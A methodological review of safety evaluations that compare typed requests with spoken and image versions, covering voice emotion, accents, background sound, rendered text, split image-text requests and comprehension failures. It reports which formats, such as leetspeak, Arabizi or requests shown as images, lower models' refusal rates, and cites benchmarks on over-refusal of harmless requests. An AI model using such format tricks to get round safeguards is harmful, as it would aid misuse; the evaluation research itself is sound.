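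Naturalness falls from 4.2 in English to 3.4 in French and Italian, so spoken English and spoken French in this set differ in voice quality as well as language. The set also includes prompts that mix two languages, in ten pairings. The paper reports naturalness for these prompts but no word error rates.

Ceccatelli and colleagues used clean synthetic speech, without accents, hesitations or background noise, as a controlled starting point. Their results therefore don't show how models would respond to people calling from a noisy street.

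### Emotion, pace and accent

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the words and the speaker fixed to find out how much the speaker's emotion matters. They generated speech for 520 harmful requests in a neutral tone and in five emotions, each at three intensities, which gave 16 recordings per request and 8,320 in total. At least three people listened to each recording, and the researchers regenerated any emotional recording if the listeners disagreed about its emotion or intensity.

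For four of the ten models, the table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer. The last two columns cover all six tones, including neutral.

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Lowest tone | Highest tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 21.7 (fearful) | 34.2 (neutral) |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 70.8 (angry) | 81.0 (disgusted) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8 (angry) | 17.5 (neutral) |
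| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 (sad) | 8.0 (angry) |

An evaluator who tested SALMONN 7B only with the neutral voice would report that speech raised unsafe answers by about 11 points, while one who used only the fearful voice for the same words would report a fall of 2 points. No single tone was the worst for every model, so an evaluator can't pick one "worst-case" voice in advance.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity is often the riskiest, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested only the emotion that had produced the most unsafe answers from each model, and medium intensity produced the most unsafe answers in five of the ten models. In one of those five, DeSTA2.5-Audio, medium intensity produced only one more unsafe answer than low intensity, out of 520 requests.

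Emotion also changed the pace of speech. The disgusted recordings lasted 8.35 seconds on average and the fearful ones 6.98, although the words were the same. Some of the apparent effect of disgust could therefore come from slower speech. An evaluator could test this by adjusting the recordings to equal lengths and repeating the evaluation.

The evidence on accent is mixed. Aloufi and colleagues made 48 synthetic versions of each prompt, varying the speaker, accent and emotion. The severity of responses differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio, and between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4-Multimodal. Using real voices, Savoldi and colleagues found a negligible or statistically non-significant difference between native and non-native English speakers in five of eight models. The largest effect was in GPT-Realtime-2, which gave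 non-native speakers more harmless but unrelated answers, a sign that it had misunderstood them.

Synthetic accents might exaggerate the features of real accents, which would help explain the difference. But the RedVox comparison was small, and each volunteer recorded a separate set of requests, so the two groups of speakers didn't read the same material.

### One voice or many

Using one voice for every request ensures that differences between requests don't come from differences between speakers. Aloufi and colleagues used a neutral female voice with an American accent throughout their main safety test. But the result was measured only with that voice, and SALMONN 7B's results show that another delivery could reverse it.

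Using many voices makes the result more general, provided that every voice reads every request. If one voice reads the mild requests and another reads the severe ones, nobody can separate the effect of the voice from that of the request. In a crossed design, with *n* requests and *m* voices, let *p*ᵢ(*v*) be the probability of a usable harmful answer to request *i* in voice *v*. The spoken average for that request is

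*s*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ(1) + *p*ᵢ(2) + … + *p*ᵢ(*m*)) / *m*

The format effect for the request is *s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ(typed English), and the effect of voice *v* is its average distance from the spoken averages:

*a*(*v*) = [(*p*₁(*v*) − *s*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ(*v*) − *s*ₙ)] / *n*

Suppose voice A draws harmful answers to 14% of the requests, voice B to 10%, and typed text to 8%. The spoken average is 12%, so the format effect is +4 points, and the two voices are 2 points above and below that average. If the evaluator can't test every combination, assigning voices to requests at random prevents a systematic mismatch, though the estimates will be less precise.

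*Safety for Whom?*, the October 2026 benchmark for wearable assistants, tested each of 290 requests in five synthetic voices: a girl, a boy, two women and a man. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave unsafe responses to between 68.3% and 72.1% of the requests, depending on the voice. The largest gap, 3.8 points, was not significant after a Holm correction. The unsafe response rate was 2.8 points lower for the boy's voice than for the man's, with a 95% interval from 6.6 points lower to 1.0 higher, so a moderate effect remains possible.

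The 290 requests produced 1,450 recordings, but in only five voices from three speech generators. These five voices can be compared with each other, but they are too few to support general claims about children or men. The paper notes that with only two male voices, the effect of sex can't be separated from the effect of the individual speaker.

### When background sound changes the request

Background sound can change the meaning of a request even when every word is clear. Someone who asks how to break down a door might be a burglar, but if a smoke alarm and a crying child can be heard in the recording, the speaker is more likely to be trying to rescue someone. A typed version that included only the words would be a different request.

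In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases. They generated videos of 50 scenes, such as emergencies, farm work and sports, and kept the soundtracks. For each scene they produced ten spoken requests that sound harmful alone but harmless in context. Four language models voted on whether each pairing of request and scene qualified. Variations in gender, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000 recordings. Transcribing the speech back to text gave a word error rate of 2.64%.

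Word error rate doesn't measure whether the background makes a harmful request harmless, so three people also judged a sample of 50. By majority vote, 92.0% of the requests were harmful without the background, and 95.3% were harmless with it. Any evaluator who adds sound to a recording should likewise have listeners judge the request with and without the sound.

The twelve tested models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these harmless requests. When the researchers added a written description of the background, every model's average refusal rate fell. They conclude that the models make too little use of background sound when judging safety. The result doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the smoke alarm or detected it but gave it too little weight.

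Changes in the speaker had no consistent effect. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female ones.

A recording with no background sound is the safest choice for a plain comparison of text with speech. An evaluator who wants realistic noise should choose sounds that give no clue about what the speaker is doing.

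### What direct comparisons have found

An early comparison, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the wrapper instruction can matter. It tested five audio models on 350 harmful questions in three forms: typed alone, typed with a wrapper that asked for detailed steps, and played as synthetic speech with nearly the same wrapper. The table gives the percentage of attempts that drew a harmful answer, with differences in percentage points.

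| Model | Typed alone | Typed with wrapper | Spoken with wrapper | Added by wrapper | Added by speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5 | 19.5 | 56.7 | +12.0 | +37.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6 | 10.9 | 28.1 | +4.3 | +17.2 |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0 | 50.5 | 52.1 | +26.5 | +1.6 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9 | 62.6 | 68.8 | +23.7 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Adding the wrapper to typed text produces nearly all of SALMONN-7B's 28-point gap between text and speech. Without that middle condition, the whole gap would look like a weakness to speech. For the two Qwen models, most of the gap remains after accounting for the wrapper. SALMONN-7B also gave many irrelevant answers, which lowered its rates of harmful answers and may have hidden part of an effect.

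These models are old now, but the design is still worth copying if the wrapper is changed in two ways. It shouldn't ask for extra detail, because that changes the content of the request, and its wording should fit both formats. Here the typed version described the question as the content of a recording, although the model had received no recording. Feng and colleagues gave the spoken requests an accompanying text prompt and gave the originals as text alone, so their gaps between text and speech may be partly due to the wrapper. Their comparisons between emotions don't have this problem.

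RedVox has another mismatch. Its spoken condition puts the harmful part of the request in a recording, followed by a short typed question, while its text condition is entirely typed. Savoldi and colleagues chose this design to reduce misunderstandings, and acknowledge that it adds a difference in format. Among the open models, the share of unsafe or borderline responses was generally lowest for text alone, higher for text with a recording that contained no speech, and highest for spoken requests. For Voxtral, adding silence or noise to an unchanged typed request raised that share by up to 20 points.

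Aloufi and colleagues matched the two formats more closely in their March 2026 evaluation. They used 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, and generated every recording directly from the typed text in one voice and at a standard loudness. A judge first checked that the model had understood the prompt. The paper reports a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. These figures are relative declines in safety from text to audio, so 31% doesn't mean 31 more harmful answers per 100 requests.

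*Safety for Whom?* measures the gap between text and speech by whether a model could identify what the user wanted to do and what harm might follow. Every query came with the same video in both formats. The table shows the percentage of queries for which five of the nine models correctly identified both the user's goal and the possible harm.

| Model | Typed query | Spoken query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
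| VITA-1.5 | 26.0 | 13.7 | −12.3 |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 27.5 | 19.9 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 70.7 | −1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 84.4 | 82.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.3 | 46.9 | +3.6 |

VITA-1.5 often failed to identify the user's intended action, and its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 33.7%. Baichuan's accuracy at identifying the action fell by less than 4 points, but its accuracy at identifying the harm fell by almost 13 points. These figures don't measure how often the models refused.

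The researchers instructed the speech generator to hesitate, to vary its tone from curious to slightly urgent depending on the situation, and to sound like a different person in each utterance. This makes the recordings more realistic, but the speaker's mood can change with the request, while the typed version has no such cues.

### Models that transcribe first

How to interpret a safety gap between the written and spoken versions of a request depends on how the model processes sound. A cascade transcribes the speech and passes only the transcript to a language model. If the instructions are the same in both formats, a gap beyond chance variation must therefore come from differences between the transcript and the original text. If the transcript leaves out a smoke alarm in the background, the language model also can't use that sound to tell that a harmful-sounding request is part of a rescue.

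A model that processes sound directly can mishear words, respond differently depending on the voice, or apply its safety training less reliably to audio. Developers usually build such a model by adding an audio component to an existing text model. Foo and Lee (2026) studied five of these models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* and found that the tendency to refuse depended mainly on the inherited text model and little on the parts of the audio interface they tested.

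A single study can include both kinds of system. Ceccatelli and colleagues sent audio directly to eight models, but Audio Flamingo 3 tended to describe the recording instead of answering it, so they had it write a transcript first and answer from that. The Audio Flamingo 3 results therefore reflect transcription followed by a text response, and shouldn't count as evidence about how models react to a voice.

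Comparing a cascade with a direct system is fair only if both use the same language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) does this by pairing the speech recogniser Whisper with the language model underlying each speech system, such as Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox. Using a different language model understated the agreement between the two designs by up to 0.13 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Even a matched pair may differ in safety, because training on audio can change the language model. Yang, Qu and colleagues found that Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plain typed questions, compared with 2.2% for the text model it was built on.

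### The transcript condition

For a model that processes sound directly, the evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the same model three times: with the original text, with the recording, and with the model's own transcript of the recording as typed text. The gap then splits into two parts:

speech − original text = (transcript − original text) + (speech − transcript)

If harmful compliance is 10% for the original text, 12% for the transcript and 20% for speech, changes in the words account for 2 points of the 10-point gap. The other 8 come from something the transcript doesn't capture, such as the voice or the way the model handles audio. If the transcript result were 19%, most of the gap would come from the words, which would be a reason to check the recordings.

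The split is only approximate because writing a transcript is a different task from answering a request. A model may transcribe "fake" correctly and still overlook it when it answers. It may also refuse to transcribe a harmful request or tone down the wording, and the evaluator needs to count those cases separately. Errors can cancel out in the average, so the evaluator should compare results request by request.

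The wrapper has to be the same in all three conditions. The effect of silence on Voxtral suggests adding a fourth condition, which pairs the typed transcript with a silent recording of the same length. If compliance rises from 12% to 18% when the silent file is attached, most of the remaining gap comes from the presence of audio, and only about 2 points come from the speech itself.

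## Making image versions of the same request

An image version of a typed request can be a picture of the words, a picture of what the words are about, or a picture and typed text that make sense only together. Papers compare all three kinds with typed text, but some kinds allow a closer comparison than others.

### Three kinds of image version

A rendered version of the scam request is an image of only the request's words. For an illustrated version, the evaluator types the whole request and attaches a relevant picture, such as a pensioner opening an envelope. For a split version, the picture might show a tax office letterhead beside a list of pensioners, while the evaluator types only "Write a letter asking these people to pay."

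| Kind | What an evaluator can hold equal to a text version | What changes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered | Every word of the request | The model has to read the words, which now have a typeface, size and layout |
| Illustrated | The whole typed request | The picture adds details that the typed request leaves out |
| Split | The general aim | The wording, and how openly the request states its aim |

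Rendering the seed request as an image of its text is the closest visual equivalent of reading a script aloud. Software can draw the exact words, so any change in content comes from the model misreading them.

An illustrated request contains the same typed words as the text version, so comparing the two measures the effect of adding a relevant picture. But the picture can also change the request, since a picture of a frightened pensioner suggests a crueller scam than a picture of a smiling one, and an image generator may add details nobody asked for. Generated pictures therefore need their own checks, like those in Omni-SafetyBench, a test set that spans several formats.

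Whoever writes the text version of a split request has to decide how much to spell out. "Write a letter asking the pensioners on this list to pay, on tax office paper" describes the scene neutrally, while "Write a fake tax letter to cheat these pensioners" states a purpose that the picture only implied. A model may refuse the second version more often just because it is more explicit.

### The instruction that comes with the image

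A request shown as an image usually needs a typed instruction telling the model what to do with the image, which the typed version lacks. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent typed requests unchanged, but when the request was an image, they told the model to follow the instructions in it. Any difference in the model's responses could therefore come from the image or from the added instruction.

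The remedy is to vary the text and the image separately:

| Condition | Typed part | Image | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Seed request | None | The reference |
| Text with a blank image | Seed request | White rectangle | The effect of attaching any image |
| Text with an unrelated image | Seed request | Ordinary photograph | The effect of visible content that has nothing to do with the request |
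| Rendered text | Neutral instruction | Seed request | The effect of moving the words into the picture |
| Benign rendered text | The same neutral instruction | Harmless request | Whether the model refuses pictures of text in general |

Suppose a model gives usable harmful answers to 10% of typed requests, 16% of typed requests with a blank image and 24% of requests rendered as images. The gap between typed and rendered requests is 14 points, but attaching a blank image to the typed requests is enough to produce 6 of those points.

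The other 8 points still reflect two changes, because the request moves into the image and the neutral instruction replaces it as the typed text. An evaluator can separate these by adding a sixth condition with the typed request, the instruction and a blank image. The instruction then has to make sense whether the request is typed or shown in the image, for example "Respond to the request in this message." Benchmarks that also vary the language need the full set of conditions in each language.

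The benign condition matters most when a model looks very safe. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons before it answers, after extra safety training on the VLGuard dataset. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of rendered requests, but it wrongly rejected 99.8% of the harmless requests in another test, in which the model judges whether each pairing of a picture and text is safe.

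### Ten models under 24 conditions

The most complete crossed design so far is VISAFE-EVAL, from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., August 2026). VLMs are vision-language models, which accept both images and text. VISAFE-EVAL pairs each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture related to the request, and the words of the request in plain type, handwriting or a poster style.

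Each image condition comes with three kinds of typed text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a text the paper calls procedural. The procedural text says that the image shows an activity and asks for detailed steps to perform it. This makes 24 conditions and about 11,300 inputs per model.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent for five of the ten models. In the first four data columns, the harmful request is typed. In the last column, the request appears only in the image, in plain type, and the typed text is the procedural instruction.

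| Model | Text alone | Blank image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Rendered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 78.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 61.7 |

A blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate by 10.0 points, or about 47 requests, and lowered GLM's by 7.4 points. It also raised Gemma's rate and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. It changed the other six models' rates by no more than 1.5 points.

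Qwen3-VL-2B also refused more of the harmless questions when they came with a blank image (15.3%, up from 6.1%). Zhang and colleagues also found in their blank-image experiments that this model became stricter with harmless requests.

All ten models refused harmful typed requests more often with an ordinary photograph than with a blank image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the photograph left the refusal rate almost unchanged, while the blank image lowered it by 5.5 points. A blank image therefore can't represent every harmless picture, which is a reason to include both conditions.

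Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate was 13.3 points lower for rendered requests than for typed ones, and 23.3 points lower than for typed requests with a blank image attached. The first comparison understates the drop because attaching an image made this model stricter. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, the blank image accounts for 5.5 points of the 11.9-point difference between typed and rendered requests.

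The procedural instruction asks for detailed steps, which changes a request for a letter into a request for a method, so the effect that remains after accounting for the blank image doesn't come purely from reading words in a picture. VISAFE-EVAL also has no harmless rendered requests, so it can't show how often these models refuse pictures of text in general. It also includes rendered words alongside the typed harmful request, but there the picture only repeats the typed text.

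Illustrated requests gave mixed results as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate was 14 points lower with a related harmful picture than with an ordinary photograph, while Gemma's was the same with both. When the harmful picture came with only the procedural instruction, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Those rates don't measure refusal of the original requests, because the picture alone doesn't convey the request. For example, a picture of a pensioner with an envelope doesn't show that the user wants a scam letter.

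Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". This fits the five models that refused more than 90% of typed harmful requests under every image condition, but fits Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM less well. Zhang and colleagues cite this conclusion and argue that the refusal rate from a test without a content-free image no longer holds once a user attaches one.

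The choice of requests also limits the result. Li and colleagues started with 1,873 harmful requests and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Most models' refusal rates were therefore already high, so adding an image could lower them much more than it could raise them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests that models reliably refuse. The judge, GPT-4o, counted warnings and evasive answers as refusals and had no separate label for harmless answers, so these rates can't be converted into harmful-compliance rates.

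*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) offers one possible reason for the blank-image effect. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it refused typed requests with its activity when it answered them, and treated the average difference as a "refusal direction". In Gemma3 4B, safe and unsafe images both moved the activity strongly in that direction. When the researchers subtracted the average activity for plain images in random colours, safe and unsafe images became easier to tell apart. This could explain why some models become stricter when they receive any image, but not why GLM becomes more permissive.

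### When the typed text gives the harm away

Some tests claim to measure safety on images although the typed text already contains everything harmful. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. If *J* is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, a pair of text *T* and image *I* has leakage when

*J*(*T*, *I*) = *J*(*T*) = unsafe

If a request for a scam letter comes with a picture of a scam letter, a model can refuse based on the text alone.

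Hu and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision to check four existing test sets. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of unsafe pairs whose text was also unsafe on its own.

| Test set | Pair unsafe | Pair and text alone both unsafe | Share with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% | 99.3% |
| JailbreakV (unmodified requests) | 65.36% | 65.00% | 99.4% |
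| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91% | 30.00% | 97.1% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 99.7% |

These figures would look much the same if the classifier made little use of the images. A good check would be to test whether it flags pairs that people consider harmful only because of the image. The researchers did prefer GPT-4o as the judge for the leak-free pairs they later built.

Leakage can change which model looks safer. The researchers gave one version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B extra safety training with text alone and another with pairs of images and text. On JailbreakV, the text-trained version responded safely about 96% of the time and the pair-trained version about 82%. On VLSBench, which avoids leakage, the order reversed, and the text-trained version scored 14.0% and the pair-trained version 21.3%.

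VLSBench generated harmful questions together with image descriptions, or started from existing images and generated questions about them. GPT-4o then rewrote each question to sound harmless and filtered out rewrites that still revealed the harm or had lost the original meaning. If a question had no image, an image generator made one, and another model checked it against the description and requested changes. After a final automatic filter and a manual review, 2,241 question-image pairs remained.

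Most models at the time did badly. GPT-4o refused or gave a safety warning for 21.4% of the pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 49.8%. These low scores don't measure a format effect, because the pairs have no text version for comparison. A model may also miss the danger in a split request because it overlooks an object in the picture, or because it sees everything but doesn't make the connection.

The researchers replaced the picture with a written caption in 200 of the pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 22.5% (13 more safe responses), but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5% (11 fewer). The paper concludes that captions make these models safer, but this result supports that for only one of the two.

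Leakage is necessary when an evaluator wants to know whether an attached picture makes a model more willing to answer a harmful typed request, because that request has to stay in the text. The result describes the effect of the attachment, and the evaluator shouldn't present it as evidence that the model recognises harm in images.

### Turning a picture and a question into one sentence

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares split requests with text versions. Its safety set contains 1,087 pairs of a picture and a text that each look harmless but are dangerous together. Such pairs are rare in existing data. When the researchers searched about 80,000 examples from one dataset for pairs with a harmless picture and a harmless text, they found only 40.

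For the text-only baseline, the language model Gemini combines each picture and its question into a single sentence meant to preserve the original intent. A second model, GPT-5-Nano, judges the responses to both versions. The measure is

difference = safety score (picture and text) − safety score (combined sentence)

where the safety score is the percentage of responses that the judge marked safe. The score was lower with the picture for 12 of the 13 models compared.

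| Model | Picture and text | Combined sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2 | 50.0 | −13.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 43.0 | 54.6 | −11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9 | 63.2 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3 | 70.5 | −0.2 |
| MiniCPM-4.5 | 44.9 | 40.2 | +4.7 |

Across all 13 models, the average difference was −6.8 points. Even the combined sentences drew many unsafe responses, so images can't be the only problem. Qwen3-VL-8B's average difference was near zero, but it scored 26.4 points higher with pictures on requests for practical help with harm, so its score must have fallen on other requests.

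Combining a picture and a question into one sentence could exaggerate the gap, because the sentence can state a danger that the model would otherwise have to work out for itself. If the picture shows a bottle of bleach beside a bottle of vinegar and the user asks whether to mix "these", the combined sentence has to name both chemicals. Part of the gap may therefore come from how explicit the request is.

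The selection of pairs also makes a gap between the image and text versions more likely. For the pairs adapted from existing datasets, Liu and colleagues kept only those whose image version drew an unsafe or controversial response from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they did not apply the same rule to the text versions. This makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B's difference of −9.3 points the hardest to interpret, but it could also affect the results for models with similar weaknesses.

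An evaluator could reduce the first problem by writing two text versions. One would keep the typed question and replace the picture with a plain description of what it shows, so the model would still have to connect the two. The other would be the combined sentence. If a model handles the combined sentence much more safely than the version with the description, the explicit wording affects how safely it responds even without an image.

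*CSR-Bench* also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which could serve as benign controls. But the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for them. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63.1% of them normally in one table and 84.1% in another. The safety scores above are the same in both tables.

### Whether the model can read the picture

An image of a request tests safety only if the model can read the text. Sun and colleagues found that most models kept their accuracy on ordinary exercises when images shrank to half their original resolution, but did much worse below that. Handwriting reduced accuracy the most of the four text styles they tried. Models also did better with a compact version in 10-point type than with some higher-resolution versions.

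In *VISTA-Bench*, rendering the question as an image lowered accuracy by 15.2 points on average when the question was the only image, but by only 10.5 points on tasks that also included another picture. The paper suggests that the other picture helps models guess words they have misread.

In April 2026, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported how legibility affects the rate of harmful answers. They tested 1,000 harmful prompts as typed text and as images, with black type in twelve font sizes on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The gap is the image rate minus the text rate, so a negative gap means that the typed version drew more harmful answers. The table gives rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

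| Model | Typed | Image, 6-pixel type | Image, 20-pixel type | Gap at 6 pixels | Gap at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 0.3 | 7.7 | −35.3 | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 1.2 | 16.4 | −45.4 | −30.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 73.8 | −70.0 | −11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 23.9 | 48.2 | −25.0 | −0.7 |

Mistral appears far safer with images than with text when the images use 6-pixel type, but most of that advantage disappears at 20 pixels, which suggests that the model often couldn't read the smaller type. From 10 pixels upwards, font size made little difference for any of the four models.

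Distorting the image had a similar effect. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%, but moderate blur barely changed Mistral's. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for both models and left GPT-4o's at about 6%. These reductions are evidence of better safety behaviour only if the model could still read the request.

The paper reports the undistorted 20-pixel condition twice, with slightly different results. Qwen3-VL-4B gave harmful answers to 48.2% of the prompts in one table and 43.4% in the other. This unexplained 4.8-point difference is much larger than the model's 0.7-point gap between image and text, so that gap could easily have had the opposite sign.

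A typeface can affect the result even when the model reads every word. In VISAFE-EVAL, Gemma-4-31B received harmless typed questions with harmful words in the attached picture. It refused 32.1% of the questions when the words were in plain type, 21.6% in handwriting and 13.6% in the poster style. Gemma may have refused less often because it misread the decorative versions, or because it treated the words on a poster as part of the scene instead of as a request.

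An evaluator should choose a plain typeface, fix its size in pixels, and report the size of the image after any automatic shrinking. Testing at least two readable text sizes takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on text size. Asking the model to transcribe a sample of the images before the main test would also catch the worst reading failures.

### Why two studies found opposite gaps

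Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the typed versions drew more harmful answers from all four models they tested. In November 2026, Yousaf and colleagues reported the opposite for three models that reason before answering. They took 100 samples from FigStep, a collection of harmful instructions shown as pictures of text, and tested each instruction both as text and as an image. In both conditions, they added a safety instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse.

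| Model | Typed | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% | +51.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% | +19.0 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% | +13.9 |

Most of the largest gap, 51.5 points, arose because the safety instruction worked better on typed text than on images. Without it, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers to 55.6% of the typed instructions and 70.1% of the images, a gap of 14.5 points. Adding it eliminated harmful answers to typed instructions but reduced those to images by only 18.6 points, to 51.5%.

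LLaVA-CoT also ran differently in the two conditions. The typed version had no image, and the model doesn't use its multimodal reasoning mode without one. Yousaf and colleagues point this out in a footnote. Attaching a blank image to the typed version might have kept the model in the same mode for both.

With 100 samples, the smaller gaps are imprecise. If the typed and image results were independent, a 95% interval for R1-OneVision's gap would run from about 1 to 27 points. Pairing the two versions of each instruction in the analysis might narrow it. Figures such as 25.3% can't come from exactly 100 single responses, so some responses may have gone unscored.

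The two studies also used very different requests. The 1,000 prompts in the April study already contained wording designed to defeat refusals, so its gaps between text and images partly measure how well that wording works in a picture. For GPT-4o, one family of 229 machine-modified prompts drew harmful answers 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images. These prompts make up less than a quarter of the set but account for more than half of the model's gap. The largest family, with 582 prompts, had rates of 10.1% as text and 2.2% as images.

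Since the models, requests and added instructions all differ, the results don't contradict each other despite their opposite signs. To find out which difference matters, an evaluator could run all seven models on the same unmodified requests, with and without the safety instruction, and attach a blank image to every typed version.

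## Telling a format effect from a failure to understand

When Balakrishnan and colleagues shrank the type in their images, Mistral-Large-3 gave far fewer harmful answers, probably because it often couldn't read the requests. Failures like this can occur in any format, and they distort safety results in either direction. A model that can't understand a request seldom gives a usable harmful answer, so it looks safe. It also has no reason to refuse, so an evaluator who counts only refusals will think it dangerous.

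In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found a real safety gap and a failure to understand in the same results. Native speakers scored six models' responses to 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Models that refused up to 69% of the English requests refused as few as 0% of the Yoruba ones, which the researchers attribute to incomprehension. They warn that poor comprehension also held down the number of harmful answers in Yoruba. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, showed understanding of only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Even so, most models gave harmful answers more often in the Nigerian languages than in English, and GPT-4o Mini's rate was 23 points higher in Yoruba.

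### Four outcomes

To tell a format effect from a failure to understand, an evaluator can sort every response into four categories: refusals, harmful answers, on-topic but harmless answers, and off-topic or unusable responses. If the evaluator records only whether the model refused, the other three categories are lumped together. Recording only harmful answers has a similar problem, because refusals can't then be distinguished from gibberish.

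*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, November 2026) shows how much this can change a result. The study gave ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms. Arabic appeared in its own script and in Arabizi, an informal spelling in Latin letters and digits. Hindi appeared in Devanagari, its usual script, and in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing it in Latin letters. English appeared in normal spelling and in Leetspeak, where digits replace some letters. The table gives the average percentage of responses with each outcome.

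| Written form | Refusal | On-topic answer | Off-topic or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, own script | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Arabic, Arabizi | 25.4 | 5.0 | 69.7 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 92.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Hindi, ITRANS | 31.8 | 8.7 | 59.6 |
| English, normal spelling | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| English, Leetspeak | 47.8 | 0.4 | 51.8 |

Off-topic text rose from 1.2% of responses in Arabic to 64.2% in Arabizi, replacing nearly all of the lost refusals, while on-topic answers became slightly rarer. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would still put the success rate at 6.8% in Arabic and 74.6% in Arabizi.

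A second judge then checked the on-topic answers for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 116 of all 12,000 responses. According to the per-model figures, 50 of these were in the three rewritten forms and 66 in the ordinary ones, so harmful answers didn't become more common. The 96-token limit on responses might have cut off some harmful detail, but a check with a 256-token limit on 750 rewritten requests found only 11 harmful answers.

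In the study, the models that read Arabizi best refused more requests but also gave more harmful answers. Gemma-2-2B refused 4% of the Arabizi requests and gave no harmful answers, while Gemma-3-27B refused 74% and gave harmful answers to 4.0%. Larger models may read Arabizi better still, so these averages may not hold for them.

Some responses don't fit neatly into the four outcomes. Ceccatelli and colleagues count an empty reply as a refusal, Bin Safi counts it as unusable, and Zhou and colleagues count it as missing data. This choice can affect the results. In the experiment that translated one part of a request, counting ten empty replies as failures to refuse would have inflated differences of about 5 points by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

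A model may also decline because of the language rather than the harm, for example by apologising that it can't write Hindi well. This sounds like a refusal but isn't evidence about safety training, so it needs a separate label. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) audited 200 non-harmful answers from small models that had to respond in Chinese or Hindi. An automated judge classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as language excuses or failed answers.

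### Inferring understanding from the response

Off-topic responses suggest that a model didn't understand the request, but they don't prove it. The easiest way to test comprehension is to have a judge read the response, since a model that answered or refused the request must have understood it. Anyanwu and colleagues used human annotators in a similar way, counting a request as understood if the reply addressed its content.

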